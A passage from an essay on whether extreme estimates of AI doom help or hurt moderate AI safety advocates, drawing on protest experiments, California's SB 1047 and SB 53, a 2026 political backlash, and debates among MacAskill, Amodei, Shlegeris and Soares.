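A very high estimate of AI risk can also reduce support for moderates. A legislator hears that AI has a 95% chance of killing everyone and finds the claim absurd, or worries about what someone who believes it might do. The legislator then groups the speaker with everyone else who warns about AI, and is less willing to listen to a campaigner who wants only a testing law.

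The loss can be much smaller than the ridicule. Suppose half the members of a legislature find the estimate absurd, 40% of those members lump its author together with the moderates, and half of that group then trust the moderates less:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

In a hypothetical case, the moderates lose credibility with a tenth of the legislature. The example shows why mockery of an extreme estimate doesn't by itself establish a negative radical flank effect.

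Listeners may associate moderates with radicals on their own, or a counter-movement (the organised opponents of AI safety regulation) may encourage them to, for example by calling everyone who wants a testing law a "doomer". Radicals could prevent much of the association that listeners make on their own by keeping quiet. They have less control over the counter-movement, because opponents choose whom to quote and can keep using a label after its original targets fall silent.

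Greenwood's *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (2026) seems to be an example of the first kind. Greenwood, who writes a newsletter about drones, compares AI safety researchers to imaginary drone experts who worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. But Greenwood approves of the long, boring process that produced real drone rules, and contrasts it with having no meaningful rules. So someone can feel contempt for people who predict extinction and still support ordinary regulation.

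### The activist's dilemma

Experiments on protest have measured support for a movement separately from support for its cause. For *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. Extreme actions reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five.

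People's politics made little difference. Conservatives cooled towards anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals cooled towards anti-Trump protesters who held up his supporters' cars, according to an account by Stanford Graduate School of Business. In the last three experiments, the researchers also modelled how extreme actions reduced support. People thought the actions were immoral, so they felt less emotional connection to the activists, identified with the movement less and supported it less.

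It is less clear whether these findings apply to words. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, a 2017 working paper by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, listed "inflammatory rhetoric" among extreme tactics, along with blocking traffic and damaging property. The published version defines extreme actions as those people perceive as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. A 95% estimate of doom might count as inflammatory, but it disrupts nothing, and the experiments are weak evidence of how people react to a frightening forecast.

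The model's moral step is also hard to apply to forecasts, because listeners may think a forecast of extinction is foolish without thinking it is immoral. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre is more likely to strike people as immoral than his 99.5% doom estimate.

According to the Stanford account, the researchers thought an extreme protest was unlikely to change opinions about a cause people had debated for decades. Few people had firm views on AI regulation until recently, so public opinion of it may be easier to damage. Activists also seem to misjudge their audience. In a pilot study described in the same account, all but seven of 121 activists were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they believed doing so would increase popular support.

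### Damage to activists and damage to the cause

A 2025 study by Jarren Nylund and colleagues found that disruptive climate protest damaged only the activists' own standing. Anthropocene Magazine reports that 178 Australian psychology students and a politically representative sample of 511 people in Britain read about protesters who either held placards at a peaceful rally or blockaded a building and sprayed it with paint. The building was either a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a place where people shop, and the choice of building made no difference to the results.

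Readers thought the disruptive activists were more immoral, identified with them less and supported them less. The researchers asked the British sample more detailed questions and found no fall in support for the wider climate movement or for climate action. Nylund suggests that people may distinguish between activists and their cause more clearly on climate change than in other movements, or that concern about the climate is now too well established to be weakened this way. Neither explanation fits AI risk as well, because it is a newer subject that many people know mainly through those who warn about it.

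The study could also have missed a small loss of support, because with about 255 people reading about each tactic, it could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.25 standard deviations or more. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a much larger French experiment by Fuller and colleagues, did find lower support for climate policies.

Some of the disagreement may come from which policy researchers ask about. The University of Copenhagen (2025) describes research by Clara Vandeweerdt in which people who saw activists block a road to stop new motorways in Denmark became slightly more likely to support the motorways. Yet coverage of disruptive protests generally made climate change more important to people, much as in her British trial. If public opinion on AI followed this pattern, support would fall for the ban that radicals demand, but a testing law might avoid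 the backlash or even gain support from the attention.

### Hostile coverage

Most people learn about activists through the news, and the tone of a report could help lead them to associate moderates with radicals. Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, tested tone and tactics separately with 1,907 people in Britain. Participants earned up to £2 by counting zeros in grids, read one short report about climate activists, and then chose how much of their earnings to give to a climate charity. The report described either moderate or radical tactics, in either neutral or negative wording.

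People gave an estimated 22.9% of their earnings after neutral reports and 20.2% after negative ones, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Donations were about 1.2 percentage points lower when the tactics were radical, which could easily be due to chance, although people found those tactics much less acceptable.

Negative wording caused about the same drop when the activists were moderate (2.6 points) as when they were radical (2.7 points). Taken at face value, this suggests that hostile journalists can do damage without radical behaviour to report. But the margin of error on the comparison is about five points either way, so radicals could still make hostile coverage considerably more damaging. Each participant also read about only one group, so the experiment didn't test whether one group's reputation spreads to another.

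Mayrhofer and colleagues found some evidence that a radical group can discredit a more moderate one among hostile readers. After Last Generation appeared, the odds of a favourable comment about the more moderate Fridays for Future fell by about 39% on a right-leaning news site but did not change measurably on a left-leaning one. Much else happened in Germany over the same years, so Last Generation may not have caused the fall.

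### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, it covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological attack or a cyberattack that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

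The bill let development continue under these conditions, and its threshold for harm was far below extinction. Some opponents tied it to extinction anyway. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote that such regulation rested on an illusion of existential risk pushed by "delusional think-tanks." Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Wiener that his bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored problems such as misinformation and discrimination.

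One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose co-founder Dan Hendrycks has a p(doom) above 80%. Opponents could therefore truthfully connect the bill to his estimate. Some objections had nothing to do with extinction. OpenAI wanted the federal government to write the rules, and open-source developers feared liability for what strangers did with their models.

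Large majorities in both houses of the legislature passed the bill despite these attacks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law covering only the largest and costliest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system would be used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even basic functions of a large model. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

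Nothing in these reasons suggests that Newsom thought the bill's supporters were cranks. The first is that the bill covered too few dangers. But his stated reasons may differ from his real ones. Twelve days before the veto, he asked at a technology conference which AI risks were "demonstrable" and which "hypothetical", a distinction close to Lofgren's. He also said he worried about a chilling effect on the industry, and pressure from AI companies would explain the veto even if p(doom) estimates played no part.

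### What changed with SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The bill followed a report from an expert group Newsom had convened, whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required, and published with redactions allowed | Required, and published with redactions allowed |
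| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The comparison counts against the idea that doom rhetoric caused the first bill to fail. SB 53 also dealt with catastrophes, including a model escaping its developer's control. Talk of extinction was also louder by then, because *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had come out thirteen days before the signing. The bills differed most in the burden they put on companies, and Anthropic endorsed the new one. But two bills are a small sample, and Wiener's supporters had also learned to talk more about transparency, which may have made the bill harder to associate with doom rhetoric.

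Much the same accusation continued after a milder law was signed, even though that law dealt with disclosure rather than audits and shutdowns. In October 2025 David Sacks said Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering" and blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation.

### The threat at OpenAI

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because an activist had allegedly made a threat. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and another campaign group, PauseAI, both condemned violence, and PauseAI forbids its members from breaking the law.

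A threat gives listeners a reason to think the movement is dangerous as well as wrong. Anton Leicht, a researcher who had argued two months earlier against building a popular AI safety movement, warned that it "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, also thinks violence can make a whole movement feel tarnished. She adds that radicals can help by drawing attention to an issue. Her group credits the road-blocking campaign Insulate Britain with doing this for home insulation.

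Extreme estimates could contribute to violence if someone concludes that almost any act is justified to prevent near-certain extinction. That reasoning is poor even if the estimate is right, because an attack on one office would leave every other laboratory running and turn the public against the cause. But a movement can't control who hears its estimates or how carefully they think, and a single attack would be enough for opponents to argue that such estimates lead to violence.

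The OpenAI scare did no visible harm to moderate legislation. About a month later, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But nobody was hurt at OpenAI, and many legislators may never have heard of the threat, so this is weak evidence of how an actual attack would affect such legislation.

### The backlash of September 2026

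Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026, gave the counter-movement a much larger opportunity. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon with his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as also writing that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

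Hubinger's figure is far below 90%. Over half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey also gave 10% or more, but their estimates had no ten-year deadline, so his was somewhat more alarming. A resignation and a fairly ordinary estimate led to a radical proposal when Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

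Within a week the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of linked organisations pushing for tougher regulation.

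A Trump political adviser outside the White House wrote a memo that circulated inside it. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained the memo and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario Amodei among the people who built the network. The memo also covered abortion, veganism and concern for shrimp, without tying them directly to Amodei. Amodei has said he isn't a member of the movement, and his published estimate of doom is 10–25%. The adviser linked him to doom through his associates and didn't need an extreme estimate from Amodei himself.

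One critic outside Trump's side, a Democratic donor with money in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and dangerous. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports a different accusation, that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

### Who spread it

Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Model Republic, 2026). He identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the testing organisation METR, and arguing that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary.

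All nine predated Coxon's resignation and spiked right after it. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups such as Leading the Future, a network that AI investors and OpenAI's president had funded to oppose strict AI regulation. This is good evidence that people with an interest in preventing regulation amplified the association between safety and doom.

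Johnston's data show accounts with industry ties promoting the backlash, but they are weaker evidence that those accounts created or coordinated it. He chose accounts because they were promoting the backlash, so his data can't show what share of all criticism came from industry. People reacting separately to the same news would also tend to post at the same time. Some heavy posters had no known industry ties, and a few were on the left and dismissed the warnings as industry hype.

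"Doomer" and "hype" are nearly opposite charges. A doomer sincerely believes that AI may kill everyone, while someone who exaggerates the danger to sell a product does not. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander answers the second charge by pointing out that academics without company ties are just as worried, and that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology. This is strong evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence against regulatory capture, since a sincere executive can still favour rules that happen to suit his company. Yudkowsky has no AI company to promote, so an extreme estimate from him is, if anything, evidence against the claim that the fear is marketing.

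The campaign did not obviously reduce public concern. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. It also reports that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the attacks began. Coxon's posts and that summer's frightening news could explain the growth, and concern might have risen further without the attacks. The attackers may have cared more about persuading officials than the public.

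The November midterm elections are hard to interpret for similar reasons. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) records that Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Democrats backed by an Anthropic-funded safety network won, including Wiener, who took the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047. But most of the Republicans backed by the network lost in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so party evidently mattered more than a candidate's position on AI safety. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also stresses voters' anger about data centres, a separate grievance from extinction. At most, the results suggest that candidates could win despite an association with doom.

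### Pinker and Alexander

Some critics of doom predictions exempt AI safety from their criticism. The subtitle of psychologist Steven Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) refers to "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he compared AI to civil engineering, where safety is part of building a bridge, so nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down. This contrast is the opposite of guilt by association, since a legislator who agrees with Pinker can reject forecasts of extinction and still vote for safety testing.

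The protection covers only moderates whose own estimates are low. Pinker's main target is Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger, who has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker treats those figures as doom even though they are far below Soares's 95%, and Amodei's 10–25% overlaps with them. Pinker also starts with a story instead of a number, and a vivid story can sound absurd at any probability. He quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by Alexander, in which an AI infects people with biological weapons and sends drones to kill the survivors.

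Pinker's substantive objection is that believers in doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that keeps growing until a machine knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs only the everyday sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He argues that if each generation improves on the last, a later one will exceed human intelligence unless progress stops first, and he sees no good argument for expecting it to stop at any particular point. He lists occasions since 2019 when Pinker doubted that AI would improve much and newer models then did what older ones could not. He also cites studies that found a general factor of cognitive ability in animals as evidence against the view that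 intelligence is just a collection of separate skills.

Alexander has the stronger argument about capabilities, and events have supported him. But an AI can exceed human intelligence without killing anyone, and Pinker's point about experiments bears on how quickly such a system could gain power in the physical world. Someone could accept everything in Alexander's reply about intelligence and still put the risk at 5%.

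The exchange was also personal. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels. Pinker declined, calling debate a poor way to seek the truth. A reader looking for advice on AI testing would have learned mostly that two well-known writers were angry with each other about the risk of AI catastrophe.

### Would opponents have used the label anyway?

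Opponents' use of an extreme estimate doesn't show how much the estimate costs moderates. The cost is a difference between two situations:

cost of extreme estimates = votes lost with them − votes lost without them

Suppose an AI testing law loses 12 votes to a hostile campaign when opponents can quote a 99% estimate of doom, and 9 votes when the highest estimate they can quote is 10%. The 99% estimate then accounts for 3 of the 12 lost votes, even if opponents mention it in every speech.

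The difference seems fairly small. In September 2026 the immediate targets were Coxon, who became famous without giving a percentage, and people with estimates of 10% or a little more. Most of the attacks Johnston names, such as those on METR or the "woke left", would work equally well if nobody had published an estimate of 95%. When J.D. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris in 2025, he cited no estimate.

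Industries have also used this kind of attack against people with little or no radical flank. In *Silent Spring* (1962), Rachel Carson wrote that she was not calling for an end to all chemical insecticides. The chemical company Monsanto still published a parody in which insects overran America after a year without pesticides.

Extreme estimates probably make the wider case at least slightly easier to discredit. "Doomer" is a more convincing insult because some people do predict doom, and a listener who checks will find a bestselling book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Opponents of SB 1047 could point to a sponsor's estimate of over 80%, which is more quotable than 10%. Such estimates probably have the most effect on listeners who have not yet decided whether the label is fair, and the least on officials such as Sacks, who would oppose the same laws anyway.

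Many people would find the claim that AI could kill everyone outlandish even with a lower number attached. Hubinger's "more than 10%" was startling enough to make news around the world. Even if all radicals stopped giving figures above 90%, opponents could call him a "doomer".

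## How moderates distance themselves from extreme estimates

Moderates can influence whether audiences group them with radicals by saying publicly that a 95% estimate is far too high, or that they oppose a ban. In the Austrian experiment on climate groups, radicals raised support for the moderates only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, so distancing could determine whether a flank effect is positive or negative.

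Those moderates were criticising actions, however. A climate campaigner can condemn vandalism without casting doubt on climate change, but an AI safety researcher who calls an extreme estimate absurd is disputing a claim about the danger itself. A legislator may then trust the researcher more but worry less about AI, or decide to wait until the experts agree.

Suppose 20 out of 100 legislators oppose a testing law because they associate its supporters with radicals, and a public repudiation of the radicals wins back 10 of them. If the repudiation also convinces 12 supporters of the law that the danger is exaggerated, and they change sides, the law has two fewer votes than before.

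Moderates in AI safety have distanced themselves from extreme estimates by disputing the numbers, declining to give their own, objecting to the tone, and rejecting the policy while sharing the concern.

### MacAskill's criticism of the book

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a short review. In autumn 2025 he clarified his position in the comments on Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He called the risk of an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high", and gave 1–40% as an example. He had earlier put it at 1–10% on a podcast.

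MacAskill also disagreed with the book's strategy. He wanted to try many measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI down once it begins to improve itself rapidly. He feared that readers would neglect these easier measures, accept dangerous trade-offs such as concentrating AI development in very few hands, or give up because a ban lasting decades seemed impossible.

MacAskill had reason to worry about being associated with radicals. In 2024 he tried to persuade a potential donor to start funding AI safety. The donor took AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, but thought the term meant stopping AI development, considered that hopeless, and was annoyed by what seemed a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME essay was a big factor.

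If he guessed right, radicals cost moderates an enormous amount of money. But this is one man's account of a single conversation, and the donor objected to a ban rather than an estimate.

The reaction to MacAskill's review also shows a drawback of distancing. Bensinger, who works at MIRI, thought MacAskill was broadly content with how AI companies were behaving. Buck Shlegeris told Bensinger that he had thought this reading was a "ridiculous straw man", since MacAskill had called the risk of takeover "enormously important". Bensinger admitted his mistake but expected most readers to get a similar impression.

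MacAskill partly agreed, accepting that people who didn't know his other work might have missed how worried he was, and added that the current situation was crazy. Bensinger had reasons to read the review defensively, because his employer's president co-wrote the book. But he had also followed the subject for years, and a legislator with only ten minutes to read the review could easily misread it the same way.

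Other reviewers disputed the book's certainty or its reasoning. Kraus (2025) treated the central argument as unproven in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, and Collier complained in *More Was Possible* that the book never fully explained some of its premises.

### Amodei on "doomerism"

Dario Amodei declined to give a number in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that nothing in it was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". Withholding a number gives opponents no estimate to quote, but it also leaves listeners without a lower figure to compare with 95%. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% was already public, however, and the essay gives a rough idea of his view. He thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully, and he denies that misaligned AI is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles".

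He also objected to the radicals' tone. His first piece of advice on discussing risk is to "avoid doomerism", by which he means both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI in a "quasi-religious way". He believes some of the least sensible voices got the most attention in 2023 and 2024. In his view, they made a backlash inevitable by using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme actions without enough evidence.

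Amodei doesn't count all talk of catastrophe as doomerism. He says many people have thought soberly about AI risk for years, and he describes several ways AI might exterminate humanity. He asks for limited rules now and says there is a decent chance that much stronger action will be needed later.

Some outsiders placed Amodei between the two extremes, as he had placed himself. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reported that he had warned against both doomerism and dismissiveness. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* described him as presenting himself as "the adult in the room" between doomsday prophets and reckless accelerationists. Both accounts show that readers noticed him distancing himself from the extremes, but not that this made them more willing to support his proposals.

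The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called the passage on doomerism an attempt to look like a sensible middle ground. He blamed the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by economic interests, and partly on people concluding that the warnings were overblown because nobody had died yet. He thought some campaigners had overreached and considered the 2023 pause letter a mistake, but he warned that "at some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying".

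Amodei also did not name the people he was criticising. Harlan Stewart of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that this lets AI companies paint critics as "crazy weirdos" without making clear which critics they mean. A reader who learns only that "doomers" are unreasonable may also apply the word to anybody who talks about extinction, including Amodei.

In September 2026, a Trump adviser's memo linked Amodei to AI doom. Amodei had criticized doomerism eight months earlier, but that did not protect him from a determined opponent. He also called for slower AI progress that September, which may have undone some of his earlier distancing.

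### Sincere disagreement and positioning

In his essay, Amodei gives technical reasons for his moderate view. He says pessimists assume that an AI will pursue one narrow goal and seek power to achieve it, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training data. He also thinks people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat theories about them turn out to be wrong. Anthropic sells AI and benefits from a reputation for moderation, but that interest is not evidence that his view is insincere.

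MIRI replied that its argument doesn't depend on an AI having a single goal. Yudkowsky said that an AI that wanted a hundred things would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips, because power would help it get all of them. So Amodei may have misdescribed the people he was criticising. Even so, the dispute is about how AI works, and public opinion doesn't determine which side is right.

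Amodei's warning about backlash is openly tactical. It concerns how audiences react, so one can accept or reject it regardless of whether one thinks the pessimists are right about AI. Mowshowitz, a critic of Amodei on this point, found the essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier statements, which counts against the idea that Amodei adopted his views to suit the politics of 2026.

MacAskill faced a similar suspicion. Bensinger accused him of being "cagey or spin-y" in his review. MacAskill denied any such intention and replied that the risk of making people defeatist was no reason to mislead them about one's views. His saying so doesn't prove that he acts on it, but nobody in the exchange produced evidence that his public estimate was lower than his private one.

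### Shlegeris on working as a moderate

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), Shlegeris recommended the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to general readers and called its first two parts the best available introduction to the danger from AI. But he rejected its thesis and its recommendations, and wrote that "relatively incremental interventions" seemed much more promising.

Shlegeris's main objection was that the authors move between two claims. One is that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with techniques like today's. The other, which the title states, has no such condition. He expects that people will have worked with powerful AI for some time before anyone builds superintelligence, and that they will have many chances to reduce the risk during that period. He would have supported a weaker claim, that humanity's survival is uncertain and that AI companies should have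 to show an extremely low probability of extinction.

This kind of distancing should harm moderates the least, because a legislator who reads the review learns that a critic of the ban also fears AI, and has no reason to conclude that the danger is imaginary.

*An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025) explains why Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, chose moderate work. He uses "radicals" for people who seek costly restrictions on AI development, and "moderates" for people who look for cheap measures that companies might adopt. He doesn't necessarily disagree with radicals, and some of his best friends work on radical projects. He attributes some of the difference to specialisation, because he likes detailed arguments with well-informed sceptics, and most of the rest to real disagreements about AI. His moderation is therefore partly a division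 of labour, rather than a rejection of the radicals or a tactic for looking reasonable beside them.

Shlegeris argues that the work also improves his thinking. Staff at AI companies notice when he gets something wrong, and he can admit uncertainty without losing their attention. Radicals have to interest officials and voters who know little about AI, so they feel less pressure to be accurate. Campaigners for a testing law would get only some of this benefit. Shlegeris thinks officials often know a lot about the small changes moderates propose, but campaigners who need public support have much the same audience as the radicals.

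Yudkowsky replied in the comments that moderates are selected to believe "nice-sounding moderate things". He pointed to two forecasts by people around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. One gave a median date of 2050 for human-level AI, and the other put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. In his view, these people were responding to what made their colleagues comfortable, and anybody who responded to reality instead was labeled an "extremist".

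Such selection could mislead a legislator about what experts think, even if nobody lies. Suppose ten experts put the risk at 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 60 and 95%, for a median of 10%. If a committee invites only the seven who seem respectable, with estimates of 20% or less, the median it hears is 5%.

Yudkowsky's evidence is weaker than his argument. Progress in AI has made 2050 look much too late, but has not shown that 5% was too low. Other commenters corrected his description of the second forecast, and he accepted the correction. They also objected that a few moderates' mistakes don't refute a claim about the advantages of moderate work. One warned that forecasts that look foolish in hindsight may not have looked foolish at the time. Selection also affects radicals, since journalists prefer startling estimates to dull ones.

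Even Yudkowsky, who gives a 99.5% chance that AI will kill him, has distanced himself from someone on his own radical flank. He mocked Roman Yampolskiy for imagining that he had proved alignment impossible and could therefore claim a 99.9999% chance of doom.

### Soares's argument for courage

Soares thinks people in AI policy should worry less about sounding extreme. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners pick up on shame, so a speaker who seems embarrassed by the idea of extinction teaches them to find it embarrassing, while one who treats it as an obvious threat gets a more serious hearing. He also argues that listeners notice when a request doesn't fit the danger, and would find it "fishy" if people who really believed everyone was going to die proposed annual reporting requirements.

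He describes a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest remark was that AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that it might start within three years.

Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the main problem plainly. A speaker can do this politely and without a 95% estimate. In the LessWrong discussion of *A case for courage*, a reader who rejects the book's thesis agreed that people should state their own position without shame, even if it is only that the threat is real and society should do more about it.

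One of Soares's examples of courageous speech is telling a listener that AI is "your most likely cause of death". People with much lower estimates than his could say that too. An American aged 30 has roughly a 2% chance of dying from ordinary causes in the next ten years, so someone who shared Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade could truthfully say it to a 30-year-old.

Soares's best evidence is the response to his book before publication. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people who worked in AI declined to comment, and members of Congress who praised the book privately would not endorse it. Praising a book as an important contribution is also easier than supporting a ban, or even a testing law.

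California's SB 1047 is a weaker example. Soares had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction. One drafter later concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have passed. Soares noted that Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance had attacked AI regulation as a burden on a normal industry, and concluded that they had never heard the message about extinction. He acknowledges that the episode fits both views. He also describes the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, but its final version went well beyond reporting, so it was a less "fishy" response to a grave danger than he suggests.

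Shlegeris objected to the advice to treat the danger as obvious. Listeners who don't find it obvious may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and may feel unable to ask for reasons. He recommended stating concerns plainly while making clear which ones people tend to dispute. Soares largely agreed and said he wasn't asking anyone to pretend that a belief was obvious, so the two disagree more about the danger itself than about how to discuss it.

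Another reader worried that people would dismiss warnings about AI as Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money by promising a vast reward that is almost certainly imaginary. People often hear that they should act on a tiny risk because the stakes are enormous, and have learned to ignore such arguments. Soares answered that few people who had studied AI thought the danger was tiny, and that campaigners did damage by talking as if it were. This is a problem for moderates who benefit from the contrast with extreme estimates. If those estimates make 10% seem small, a moderate who appeals to the size of the stakes may seem to be asking people to act on a tiny risk.

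An outsider's reaction supports the premise about requests that seem fishy. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the blogger Wennerberg (2026) asked why AI safety researchers have so much trouble convincing people that they believe their own warnings. He found their calm very strange, because he would be terrified if he thought extinction within a year had a 10–50% chance. By contrast, he wrote that nobody would accuse Stop AI's protesters of insincerity.

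But Wennerberg was just as critical when people spoke plainly. He thought Hubinger's blunt, one-sentence statement of his fear sounded like "a fun little factoid". The protesters seemed to him to have been "driven a little bit mad". He believed they were sincere but didn't treat that as a reason to agree with them.

### The defence of the title

Critics also argued about whether the book's title was irresponsible. In *The title is reasonable* (2025), Raymond Arnold denied that it was an exaggeration, because the authors sincerely believe what it states. He also saw no obvious reasoning errors that would justify the complaint that their overconfidence would damage everyone else's credibility.

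He had more sympathy for people who disliked seeing the most extreme and simplified views get the attention. But he also thought there was a strong bias towards assuming that things will be fine, and he urged anyone who believes that everyone will probably die, "but it's hard to know", to argue for that in public. He compared the title to that of an imaginary 1950s book, "Nuclear War would kill us all". He thought the book's claim would have been false but not unreasonable, and that correcting it would hardly have changed what readers should conclude.

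Arnold makes a good case that the authors were honest. But his defence relies on the book's conditions about current techniques and current understanding, which the title leaves out, and most people who see the title will never read the book. A flank effect depends on how audiences interpret the title. Someone who finds the unqualified claim absurd may trust the next warning less, however carefully the book qualifies the claim.

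### When the numbers converge

By late 2026, moderates were publishing alarming numbers too. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, predicted that an AI able to match an AI laboratory's employees would arrive during 2027. In a response quoted by Wennerberg, Shlegeris put the chance at "maybe 20%" that, within a year, misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally, whether because they were dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage such as major wars.

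| | Estimate | Event | Deadline | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | At least 95% | Human extinction | None given; assumes current trends continue | International ban on research toward superintelligence |
| MacAskill | 1–40% | AI takeover | None given | Many measures that each help a little |
| Shlegeris | About 20% | Death, enslavement or severe disruption | One year | Cheap measures that AI companies could adopt |

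Shlegeris's number looks far below Soares's until one considers the deadline. If the risk stayed at 20% a year, the chance of such a disaster within *n* years would be

1 − 0.8ⁿ

This comes to 67% after five years, 89% after ten and just over 95% after 14. The calculation overstates how much the two men agree, because many people could survive the disasters Shlegeris has in mind, and the risk might fall after a dangerous year or two. Still, a headline writer could fairly describe either estimate as terrifying.

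If the estimates no longer separate moderates from radicals, the contrast has to come from their policies. Simpson and colleagues' experiments give little reason to expect that contrast to help moderates much, since a radical group's agenda hardly affected support for the moderates. Soares's objection about fishy requests also becomes stronger, because a person who sees a one in five chance of disaster within a year has to explain why they ask only for modest measures.

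There is a coherent explanation, which is that moderates ask for what they think they can get. Suppose cheap measures would certainly remove a quarter of a 20% risk, while a halt would remove 18 of the 20 percentage points but has only a 10% chance of happening:

cheap measures: 0.25 × 20 = 5 points

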